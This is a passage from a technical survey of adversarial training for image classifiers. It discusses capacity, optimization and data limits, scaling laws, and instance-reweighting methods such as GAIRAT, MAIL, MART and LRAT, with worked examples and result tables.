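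They also trained a ResNet-18 at bounds from 1/255 to 16/255. The adversarial training error rose markedly with ε, and at 16/255 the network fit even the clean images poorly. The robustness ratio of CIFAR-10 at 16/255 is about 0.6, so a classifier that fits every ball still exists. On SVHN, adversarial training always failed above 16/255. The closest differently labelled SVHN images are 0.094 apart, so their balls overlap when ε exceeds 12/255, and no network of any size can then fit both.

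Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attributed the CIFAR-10 results to insufficient model capacity, and wrote that fitting adversarial data takes either many parameters or enough epochs. If the same ResNet-18 would reach zero error after 1,000 epochs, it had enough parameters and needed only more training. A third possible explanation, too little data, can't account for high training error, but it often accounts for low robust accuracy on test images. The table gives an experiment for each explanation.

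| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters | Try many ways of training the same small network, including pruning a large one down to its size | None gives a low robust training error, but a larger network does |
| Hard optimization | Change only the training procedure, such as the number of epochs or the schedule for ε | The same network reaches a much lower robust training error |
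| Too little data | Add new training images and keep the network and the attack | Robust test error falls, although robust training error was already low |

Enlarging the network isn't enough to separate the first two explanations, because it changes both the number of parameters and the difficulty of optimization.

### Hard optimization

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, studied how the perturbation bound changes the optimization problem. One of their illustrations has a single input x = 1 and a single weight θ, with loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). Without an attack, a more negative weight always gives a lower loss. An attacker who can move x by ε changes the loss to

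$$\ln\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big)$$

At θ = −2, the loss is 0.13 with no attack, 0.37 with ε = 0.6 and 0.91 with ε = 1.2. A weight of zero ignores the input and always gives 0.69, so it is the best choice under the larger bound. Liu and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with any number of classes, the constant classifier likewise minimizes the adversarial loss once ε is large enough.

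The formula also has a kink at θ = 0, because the attacker switches from raising x to lowering it when the weight changes sign. With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at that point. In a deep network, a small change in the weights can likewise move the worst-case image to a different part of the ball and abruptly change the gradient that training uses. The jump can be as large as $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$, where $L_{\theta x}$ measures how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, so a larger perturbation bound allows a larger jump.

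Liu and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 networks agree with this analysis. During the first 2,000 weight updates, a larger ε made the gradients smaller, and the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradients were nearly zero in ordinary training but stayed large in adversarial training, where the weights kept fluctuating. When they shifted the trained weights slightly in both directions along the line where the loss curves most sharply, PGD produced very different perturbations for the two versions. Shifting the weights along a random direction hardly changed the perturbations.

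Narrow networks can also fail to train because their neurons die. A ReLU neuron is dead if it outputs zero for every training image, and adversarial training favours dead neurons because no perturbation of the training images changes their output. If every neuron in a layer dies, gradients can't pass through it, so the earlier layers stop learning and the network gives the same output for every image. This usually happens when the network is narrow and ε is large. The MNIST networks that always predicted one digit may therefore have had enough parameters but got stuck early in training.

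As a remedy, Liu and colleagues proposed starting training at ε = 0 and raising it gradually to the target. The table compares this warm-up, using a linear increase, with training at a constant ε. The robust error is the highest error under any single attack out of five, which include Square and both versions of APGD.

| Dataset and network | Clean error, constant ε | Clean error, warm-up | Robust error, constant ε | Robust error, warm-up |
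|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 1.56% | 1.06% | 19.58% | 17.05% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 28.25% | 23.56% | 58.65% | 58.39% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 18.62% | 18.55% | 57.26% | 55.69% |

Warm-up lowered the robust error by 2.5 points on MNIST and 1.6 points for the ResNet-18, without adding parameters. For VGG, the change in robust error is within the variation between runs, although clean error fell by almost five points. Liu and colleagues got a much larger gain by restarting the learning rate twice and combining the three networks saved during training. For the ResNet-18, this lowered the robust error to 50.98% with a constant ε and 50.68% with warm-up, so most of the gain came from the restarts and the ensemble.

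These are test errors, so they don't directly show that warm-up improved the fit to the training set. Stronger evidence against a shortage of parameters is that other researchers have obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones. Liu and colleagues concluded from this that good weights often exist for small networks but adversarial training with a constant ε doesn't find them. However, pruning can leave a network with few weights spread over wide layers, so it doesn't show that an equally small but narrow network would be robust. Parameter count also doesn't reliably measure how short of capacity a network is. In the table above, VGG has more parameters than the ResNet-18 but higher errors on CIFAR-10.

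### Too little data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a wide residual network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set almost completely under a PGD attack. The network therefore had enough parameters to fit its training data, and the optimizer found suitable weights. Its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on the training images. On MNIST, by contrast, a network reached about 90% robust test accuracy with only a small gap between training and test error.

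To explain the gap, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple problem with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with centres at θ* and −θ*. A single training example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples, whatever the model or training algorithm.

For example, suppose each example has 10,000 coordinates, the centre is 1 in every coordinate, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 in each. A linear classifier can use the single training example as its weights. Every coordinate is mostly noise, but when the classifier multiplies each coordinate of a new example by its weight and adds up the results, the signal is about 10,000 and the noise only about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

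An attacker who can change each input by 0.25 moves every input against the sign of its weight, which lowers the total by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise makes these weights large, about 4.07 on average, so the total falls by 10,170 and the classifier is wrong more than half the time. Using the average of 100 training examples as weights cancels most of the noise. The weights' average size falls to 1.01, so the attack lowers the total by only about 2,520 and the classifier is again almost always right. Both classifiers have 10,000 weights, so the improvement comes entirely from the data.

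The amount of extra data depends on the distribution. If every input value is +1 or −1, as in an idealized black-and-white image, a classifier can round each value to the nearer one and remove any perturbation smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robustness too, although a linear classifier without the rounding still needs many. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, by replacing the first convolutional layer with fixed thresholding filters. The network needed significantly fewer training images to become robust, even though the change reduced its capacity. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

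They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size, they kept the best result over all model sizes and training bounds, so that a poor choice of model would not hide the effect of the data. Reaching a given robust accuracy always took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Choosing the best model size isolates the effect of the data only if one of the networks is large enough, and the standard CIFAR-10 network in these experiments was a fairly narrow ResNet.

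On CIFAR-10, most of the errors of a large network trained in the usual way therefore come from a shortage of data, and robust overfitting is further evidence of this. It is still unknown how much of a ResNet-18's training error comes from having too few parameters and how much from the difficulty of optimization.

### Scaling laws for network size and data

Generative models can now supply millions of artificial training images, so researchers can increase network size and data together. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. With few exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once. The images came from seven generator settings, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 35.54 down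 to 1.65. A lower FID means that the generated images resemble real ones more closely.

They used TRADES with ten attack steps, which makes each iteration about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. They then fitted formulas to the loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack. With P for the number of parameters and N for the number of training images, one of the formulas is

$$L = \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{N^{\beta}} + E$$

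For perfect artificial images, with an FID of 0, the fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of images cuts the second by about the same proportion, because α and β are nearly equal. The constant E does not shrink as the network or dataset grows, and it is higher when the images are worse.

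A large network may gain little because the data term limits how far its loss can fall. With 5 million perfect images, the data term is 0.28, so even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 0.76. By Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted conversion from loss to accuracy, that is about 68% robust accuracy. With 100 million images, the data term falls to 0.14, and such a network would reach about 79%.

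Training compute is roughly proportional to P times N, so a smaller network can train on more images with the same compute. For a network with 267 million parameters trained on 100 million perfect images, the two shrinking terms are 0.06 and 0.14, which add up to about 0.21. A network with 79 million parameters can train on 338 million images with the same compute. Its terms are 0.09 and 0.11, or about 0.19 together, so its predicted loss is lower.

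Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction against the previous record for a standard WideResNet. The record was 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, set by a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters. For the same training compute, they used their formula to choose a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59% under AutoAttack and 93.11% on clean images. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million artificial images, 300 million of them distinct, along with repeated real ones. Its AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71% was a record when they published it in 2024, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%.

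As the compute budget grows, the best network size and number of images grow at almost the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, the best network has about nine times the parameters and trains on about eleven times the images. Poor images change this balance. Under a simpler fit for the worst generator, most additional compute should go into a larger network, since more bad images helped little. Using a network half the best size requires only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss, which can be worthwhile if the network will be run many times.

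One weakness of the fit is that it leaves out some runs with small networks, which did worse than the formula predicted. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded runs that combined fewer than 100 million parameters, more than 10 million images and an FID below 10. The smallest network, with 6 million parameters, clearly underfitted the largest datasets. The 79-million-parameter network belongs to the excluded group, so predicting its success meant extrapolating beyond the range of the fit. Including the excluded runs changed the fitted values only slightly.

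The underfitting also shows that small networks can run short of capacity when data is plentiful. It doesn't show whether the 6-million-parameter network had too few parameters or was too hard to optimize, because nobody in these experiments searched for better weights for a network of that size. The scaling law has the same limitation, since its first term includes every benefit of a larger network, whatever the cause.

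### The predicted limit near 90%

With perfect images and unlimited compute, the formula leaves a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Images with an FID of 1.65, the best quality in the experiments, leave a loss of 0.56 even with unlimited compute, which limits robust accuracy to about 84%. These figures extrapolate far beyond the trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for their best network.

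The research team suspected that some attacked images no longer show the labelled object, so they checked the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. Assuming the three people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team classed 727 of the images as invalid because they had either become too unclear to recognize or looked like an object of the wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

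The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The people labelled only images that had already fooled the network, and assuming they would get all the others right can only raise their score. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the result doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. Still, part of the remaining error on this benchmark is not due to a shortage of capacity, because a network that agreed with the human observers on the invalid images would be marked wrong.

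### Width and the placement of parameters

More width can also make a network less robust. To be robust on an image, a network must label the clean version correctly and keep that label under attack. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Wu, Chen and colleagues found that wider networks did better on clean images but changed their predictions more often under attack when the weight on the TRADES divergence term stayed the same. If widening a network corrects two clean images in a hundred but makes three previously robust ones vulnerable, robust accuracy can fall.

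Researchers often tune that weight on a small network and reuse it for a large one, which puts the large network at a disadvantage. Wu, Chen and colleagues argued that wider networks need a larger weight to get the full benefit of the extra width. Comparisons between sizes with fixed settings can therefore be misleading, but their result doesn't contradict the finding that larger networks can be more robust.

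Robustness also depends on where the parameters are in the network. A WideResNet has three stages (groups of layers), and the last usually contains most of the parameters because it has the most channels. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, found that reducing the capacity of this last stage can improve robustness. They also found that more parameters do not necessarily help, and that some ways of dividing a fixed number of parameters among the stages make the network more robust than others.

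These findings complicate the comparison between the two WideResNets at equal compute. The network with 79 million parameters is half as wide as the earlier record holder and twelve layers deeper, so some of its advantage may come from its shape. Bartoldson and colleagues attributed the improvement to a better balance between network size and data. Separating the two causes would require training networks of both shapes with the same number of parameters on the same images.

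### Language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues found a similar difference between data and compute for language models. Larger models gain more robustness from each adversarial example in training but less from each unit of compute. This is possible because a larger model uses more compute to process each example. A model that uses ten times as much compute per example as another saves compute only if it reaches the same robustness with fewer than a tenth as many examples.

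## How importance is measured and turned into a weight

When a network can't fit every attacked image, the training loss still influences which images it fits. Importance-weighted adversarial training uses this by multiplying each image's loss by a weight ω:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,L(\theta,\tilde x_i,y_i),\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i=1$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is the attacked copy of training image i, produced by the same attack as in standard adversarial training. A weight of 3 affects an update like three identical copies of the attacked image, and a weight of 0 removes the image. If every weight is 1, the formula is standard adversarial training. The weights have to average 1 because halving all of them would act much like halving the learning rate.

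A weighting method needs a measure of importance and a function that turns the measure into a weight. According to *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023), existing methods differ mainly in the rule for computing the weights. The early rules all rely on quantities that take little computation to obtain during training, such as a step count or a predicted probability. Some later methods learn the weights, and others use different measures. For example, *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and Atsague, 2023) combines the information an image loses under attack with the vulnerability of the clean image.

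### Counting attack steps

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proposed geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT). It gives large weights to attackable images, which lie close to the decision boundary, and small weights to guarded ones, which lie far from it. Nobody can measure this distance exactly for a large network, so GAIRAT instead uses κ, the number of PGD steps for which the image stays correctly classified.

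The attack starts at the clean image and takes K steps, usually ten. Before each step, the program checks whether the network still classifies the current copy correctly and, if so, adds one to the count κ. An image that the network misclassifies from the start has κ = 0. If the clean image and the copies after steps 1 and 2 are classified correctly but every later copy is not, κ = 3. An image that passes all ten checks has κ = 10.

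Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also described κ as the smallest number of steps that fools the network. The two definitions can give different values because PGD raises the loss, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. If the network misclassifies only the copy after step 3, the smallest number of steps is 3, but the counter reaches 9.

To check that κ is related to distance, they reduced the ten logits of a robust ResNet-18 to two dimensions and plotted them for 1,000 training images from each CIFAR-10 class. Images with a small κ generally lay near the border between two classes, and those with a large κ lay further away. But the plot shows distances between the network's outputs, while κ is meant to represent a distance between images.

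The function that turns κ into a weight is

$$\omega=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

With K = 10 and λ = 0, the expression inside the tanh is simply 5 − κ. The weights before normalization are then:

| κ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |

An image with κ = 0 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with κ = 10, so fully guarded images have almost no effect on training. Most of the drop in weight happens between κ = 3 and κ = 7. Above κ = 7, each additional step divides the weight by about 7.4.

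The constant λ moves the midpoint of the curve. At λ = −1, the weight reaches one half at κ = 4, and as λ approaches infinity, all the weights approach 1. In experiments with ResNet-18, smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy under PGD-20 and lower accuracy on clean images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tried a straight line, which gives a weight of 0.09 at κ = 10, and a sigmoid, which gives 0.0067. The tanh function is the same curve as the sigmoid but twice as steep. It produced the most extreme weights of the three and gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20.

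GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. Suppose a batch of ten images has two with κ = 0, one with κ = 5 and seven guarded images with κ = 10. The weights add up to 2.50. Rescaled to average 1, they are 4.0 for each image with κ = 0, 2.0 for the image with κ = 5 and 0.00018 for each guarded image. The seven guarded images together have about 0.01% of the total weight. If all ten images had κ = 10, each would get a weight of 1, so an image's weight depends on the rest of its batch. A batch of 128 images will rarely be so uniform.

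Early in training, κ contains little information because the network has not yet learned a useful boundary. GAIRAT therefore begins with a burn-in period in which every weight is 1. This period lasted 30 of 100 epochs in the main ResNet-18 experiments and 60 of 120 for WideResNet-32-10, and both ended when the learning rate first dropped. In standard adversarial training, the number of guarded images jumps at this drop. Shorter burn-in periods gave higher accuracy under PGD-20 and slightly lower clean accuracy.

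After the burn-in, one training iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images. Set each attacked copy equal to the clean image and its κ to 0.
2. Classify each copy and add one to its κ if the answer is correct. Then take one PGD step on the cross-entropy and project the result back into the ball. Do this K times.
3. Compute each image's weight from its κ with the tanh function.
4. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
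5. Multiply the cross-entropy of each final copy by its normalized weight, add up the results and update the network.

The check in step 2 needs almost no extra computation, because PGD has to run each copy through the network anyway to get the gradient.

Images that the network misclassifies without any attack have κ = 0 and so receive the largest weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues noted that one could discard such images as outliers if they lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, but chose to keep them. A picture of a cat mislabelled "dog" will therefore receive the largest weight in every epoch as long as the network recognizes the cat.

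Cross-entropy already gives hard examples somewhat more weight. The gradient with respect to the true class's logit has size $1-p_y$, so it is nine times as large for an image whose true class has probability 0.1 under attack as for one with probability 0.9. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argued that adversarial training weakens this effect because the network trains on the perturbations with the highest loss and so learns to prevent high losses, which makes the loss a poorer guide to importance. They called this the blocking effect and used it to justify weighting the loss explicitly.

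### Two objections to κ

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, objected that κ depends on the path of the attack. In one example, a 50-step PGD attack stopped making progress at about step 14 and the network still classified the image correctly, so κ was 50, the safest possible value. A modified attack, which uses momentum and searches for the best step size, followed a similar path but kept raising the loss and fooled the network at step 15. The image was close to failure, but its κ was high because the first attack got stuck.

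Two attacks that end at the same perturbed image can give different values of κ if one crosses the boundary earlier. The step size also affects κ. If an attack moves straight towards the boundary, halving the step size roughly doubles κ.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggested treating κ times the step size as an approximate distance. This works only for the first few steps. With a step size of 2/255 and a perturbation bound of 8/255, an image can reach the bound in four steps. A κ of 10 would correspond to a distance of 20/255, but no perturbed copy is more than 8/255 from the original. Above 4, κ mostly reflects how long the attack needed to search within the bound.

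The other objection is that κ takes only a few values. With ten steps there are eleven, and the largest is ambiguous. The last check comes before the tenth step, so κ = 10 includes both images that the tenth step breaks and images that no step comes close to breaking. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that a small share of the images with κ = 10 were still vulnerable, yet GAIRAT gives them almost no weight.

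### The probabilistic margin

As a replacement, Wang and colleagues proposed the probabilistic margin, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the largest probability of any other class:

$$\mathrm{PM}=p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j$$

The probabilistic margin ranges from −1 to 1 and is negative when the prediction is wrong. For the earlier example of a cat image with logits 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.42, compared with a logit margin of 1. Unlike κ, it can distinguish an image that the model barely classifies correctly after the attack from one that it still classifies correctly by a wide margin.

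The importance measure has three versions. The first uses the model's probabilities for the clean image, the second uses those for the attacked copy, and the third is the true class's probability on the clean image minus its probability under attack. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the clean and attacked versions reached 55.00% and 55.25% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, a difference within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues used the attacked version in their main experiments.

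Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), turns the margin into a weight with a sigmoid:

$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)}}$$

The weight is one half when PM = β, and γ sets the steepness. As in GAIRAT, training starts with a burn-in period, here 74 epochs, and the program normalizes the weights within each batch. MAIL-AT, which applies the weight to the cross-entropy of standard adversarial training, uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5. MAIL-TRADES, the version for TRADES, uses γ = 2 and β = 0.

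These settings produce very different weights. In MAIL-AT, an attacked image with a margin of −1 has a weight of 0.993 before normalization, one on the boundary has 0.0067, and one with a margin of 1 has 0.0000003. MAIL-AT therefore concentrates on images that the model misclassifies by a wide margin under attack and gives little weight to images on the boundary. In MAIL-TRADES, the corresponding weights are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, so the largest is only about seven times the smallest.

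Suppose a ten-step attack targets three training images. The model misclassifies image A after two steps, and the attack continues to raise the loss until the true class has a probability of 0.10 and one rival class has 0.80. The model misclassifies image B only at the last step, when the true class has 0.45 and the rival 0.50. It never misclassifies image C, which ends with 0.95 for the true class and 0.03 for the rival. The table gives both measures and the resulting weights, scaled to average 1.

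| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Probabilistic margin under attack | −0.70 | −0.05 | 0.92 |
| Weight in GAIRAT (λ = 0) | 2.9997 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight with the MAIL-AT settings | 2.96 | 0.04 | 0.000002 |
| Weight with the MAIL-TRADES settings | 1.64 | 1.08 | 0.28 |

GAIRAT gives images B and C the same weight, although the attack succeeds on B. MAIL-AT gives them different weights but still puts 99% of the total weight on image A. Only the MAIL-TRADES settings give image B a substantial weight in the update. The function that turns importance into a weight can therefore matter as much as the measure of importance.

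The probabilistic margin only partly resolves the objection about paths. Wang and colleagues called it path-independent because it gives the same value for any two attacks that end at the same point, but the version they used still depends on where the attack ends. In their example of the attack that got stuck, the final copy was correctly classified, so its margin would also be positive. If that margin is small, MAIL will at least give the image more weight than a clearly safe one. The version for clean images needs no attack, but it doesn't directly measure how quickly the network's confidence falls when someone changes the image.

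Wang and colleagues also compared the two measures by plotting the margins of training images for each value of κ. The typical margin was nearly the same at κ = 7 and κ = 9, and images with the same κ had widely different margins. They took this as evidence that κ is unstable. The plot shows that the measures disagree, but not which is closer to the true distance, because κ is compared only with the margin.

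The probabilistic margin also changes when the logits are rescaled. Multiplying the cat's logits by ten raises its margin from 0.42 to 0.9999 without changing any prediction. Wang and colleagues preferred probabilities because average logit distances can differ greatly between classes, which makes images from different classes hard to compare. When they replaced the probabilistic margin with the logit margin in MAIL-TRADES, accuracy under PGD barely changed, from 53.68% to 53.58%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.84% to 80.44%.

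The exact shape of the function also made little difference under PGD. A step function with only two possible weights, 0.2 and 0.8, reached 53.53%, compared with 53.68% for the sigmoid.

### Weighting other parts of the loss

MART, an earlier method, leaves the cross-entropy unweighted. Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), started from the observation that an adversarial example is only properly defined for an image that the network classifies correctly to begin with. MART therefore treats an image differently depending on how confident the network is about the clean version. Its loss for one image is

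$$-\ln p_y(\tilde x)-\ln\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\tilde x)\Big)+\beta\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D(\tilde x,x)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the attacked copy. The second term penalizes a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The third contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence D from TRADES and is the only term whose weight varies between images.

In MART, the divergence term has a weight of 0.05 if the true class has a probability of 0.95 on the clean image, and a weight of 0.70 if that probability is 0.30. An image that the network correctly and confidently classifies therefore loses most of its divergence term but keeps its full cross-entropy, whereas GAIRAT would almost remove a guarded image from training. MART does not normalize its weights, so the divergence term contributes less to the loss as the network becomes more confident.

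In TRADES, a weight can naturally go on either the cross-entropy on the clean image or the divergence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues weighted the cross-entropy, reasoning that the TRADES attack doesn't use the label, so its perturbed copies depend on the clean images for supervision. Wang and colleagues weighted the divergence, which raised accuracy under the 100-step PGD attack by 1.0 point with a ResNet-18 and 2.5 points with a WideResNet-32-10.

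There is some evidence against weighting the divergence by κ. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced MART's factor of $1-p_y(x)$ with their tanh weight, it had little effect. Keeping MART's factor and applying the tanh weight to the cross-entropy term gave a clearer improvement. These results aren't directly comparable with MAIL-TRADES, because the measure, the weighting function and the rest of the loss all differ.

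*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) varies how far the attack may perturb each training example instead of weighting the example's loss. It sets each example's perturbation bound to its estimated distance from the decision boundary.

### Weights that depend on the attack

All of these weights are based on the assumption that an image's vulnerability doesn't depend on the attack. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, using PGD and a version of the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack. Their CW attack takes the same kind of steps as PGD but maximizes the largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. They ranked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by vulnerability under each attack, and the 10,000 most vulnerable images were not the same in the two rankings.

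This matters because GAIRAT's weights are uneven. Gao, Liu and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2. If some of these images are safe under PGD but vulnerable to another attack, the network gets little training on them. In their experiments, GAIRAT was less robust to CW than standard adversarial training.

Their alternative, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image in several ways and gives each attacked copy its own weight. With m attacks, the loss for image i is

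$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\,L(\tilde x_{ij},y_i)+\Big[C-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\omega_{ij}\Big]_+L(x_i,y_i)$$

The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. If the weights of an image's attacked copies add up to less than C, the clean image gets the remaining weight, so no image drops out of training.

The weight of each copy is $2\sqrt{1-V}$, where V is a measure of safety chosen to suit the attack. V is the true class's probability for a copy made by PGD and the probabilistic margin for a copy made by CW. Gao, Liu and colleagues chose these measures because PGD is designed to make the true class unlikely, while CW is designed to make one wrong class score higher than the true class.

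For images A, B and C, the PGD copies have V = 0.10, 0.45 and 0.95, so their weights are 1.90, 1.48 and 0.45. Image A counts only about four times as much as image C. With C = 0.1, as in the experiments, the guaranteed minimum rarely matters, because two attacked copies have a total weight below 0.1 before normalization only if both values of V are about 0.999 or higher. The square root, rather than the minimum, therefore keeps most images in training.

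The formula used by Gao, Liu and colleagues gives vulnerable images more total weight than safe ones, although they described their method as weighting only within each image's group of copies, not between images. An image's total weight is C or the sum of its copies' weights, whichever is larger. The resulting difference between images is much smaller than in GAIRAT.

Simulating two attacks also roughly doubles the computation needed for training. With ten steps each, the attacks need 20 forward and backward passes per image instead of 10. The other methods use information that training already produces or that takes one more pass to compute. The table compares the methods and shows how much computation each adds to standard adversarial training.

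| Method | Quantity measured | Where | Values | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Number of correct copies, κ | Along the path of the PGD attack | Whole numbers from 0 to K | Almost none |
| MAIL, attacked version | Probabilistic margin | Final attacked copy | Continuous, −1 to 1 | Almost none |
| MAIL, clean version | Probabilistic margin | Clean image | Continuous, −1 to 1 | One forward pass |
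| MART | One minus the true class's probability | Clean image | Continuous, 0 to 1 | One forward and backward pass |
| LRAT | True class's probability for PGD, probabilistic margin for CW | Final copy from each attack | Continuous | One full attack for each additional attack type |

### The gains first reported under PGD

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested GAIRAT with a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10. They ran each method five times and reported the median. They used both PGD-20 and a stronger version, PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starting points. They also combined their weights with friendly adversarial training (FAT) and called the result GAIR-FAT. FAT stops the attack soon after it first fools the network, so it trains on milder perturbations.

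| Method | Best checkpoint: clean | Best: PGD-20 | Best: PGD+ | Last checkpoint: clean | Last: PGD-20 | Last: PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |
| FAT | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% | 88.18% | 46.79% | 45.80% |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% | 88.44% | 50.64% | 47.51% |

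At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT's accuracy rose 5.85 points under the PGD-20 attack and fell 1.17 points on clean data. GAIR-FAT improved on standard adversarial training in both robustness and clean accuracy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took these results as evidence that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is avoidable.

The gain from weighting was already smaller under PGD+, which uses more restarts and more steps than PGD-20 on the same loss. Going from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered the accuracy of standard adversarial training by 0.68 points and that of GAIRAT by 2.20. The gain shrank more for TRADES with a WideResNet-34-10. The weights raised its accuracy from 56.43% to 63.32% under PGD-20, a gain of 6.89 points, but only from 54.33% to 56.77% under PGD+, a gain of 2.44 points, which is almost two thirds smaller.

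Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also reported that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting. They attributed this overfitting to guarded images overwhelming the attackable ones late in training. From the best checkpoint to the last, accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 4.05 points with GAIRAT and 5.23 points with standard adversarial training. Under PGD+, the drops were almost the same, at 5.29 and 5.20 points. The team chose the best checkpoints by their PGD-20 accuracy on test images, which may have slightly affected these differences.

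Wang and colleagues compared more methods under a 100-step PGD attack, again on CIFAR-10. Their figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | ResNet-18: clean | ResNet-18: PGD-100 | WideResNet-32-10: clean | WideResNet-32-10: PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 87.80% | 49.43% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 86.30% | 58.74% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 84.83% | 58.86% |
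| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 86.36% | 54.88% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 84.00% | 57.40% |
| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 84.76% | 55.61% |

MAIL-AT and GAIRAT are nearly equal under PGD, and on the larger network they differ by 0.12 points, less than the variation between runs. Replacing κ with a continuous measure therefore hardly changed the result under this attack, and the case for MAIL over GAIRAT rests on results under other attacks. MART gained 4.6 points over standard adversarial training with the ResNet-18 and 6.2 with the larger network. But MART's loss has two additional terms, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weight.

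The results also varied between datasets. On SVHN, GAIRAT and MAIL-AT raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under PGD from 54.76% to 64.67% and 65.54%, respectively. On CIFAR-100, both did worse than standard adversarial training, with 25.74% and 27.62% against 28.69%. MAIL-TRADES had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, at 30.28%, but this was only slightly above the 29.83% that TRADES reached without weights.

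Gao, Liu and colleagues found an even larger gain for GAIRAT under PGD-20. With a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, it reached 62.74%, compared with 53.13% for standard adversarial training and 55.01% for LRAT. Across the three papers, the gain from GAIRAT on this network ranges from 5.9 to 9.6 points. The training schedules and attack settings differed, so a figure from one paper can't serve as the baseline for another. In all three, the test attack maximized the same cross-entropy as the training attack that supplied κ.

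## Whether limited capacity justifies weighting hard examples

In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argued from limited capacity to larger weights for attackable images. Their argument depends on four claims:

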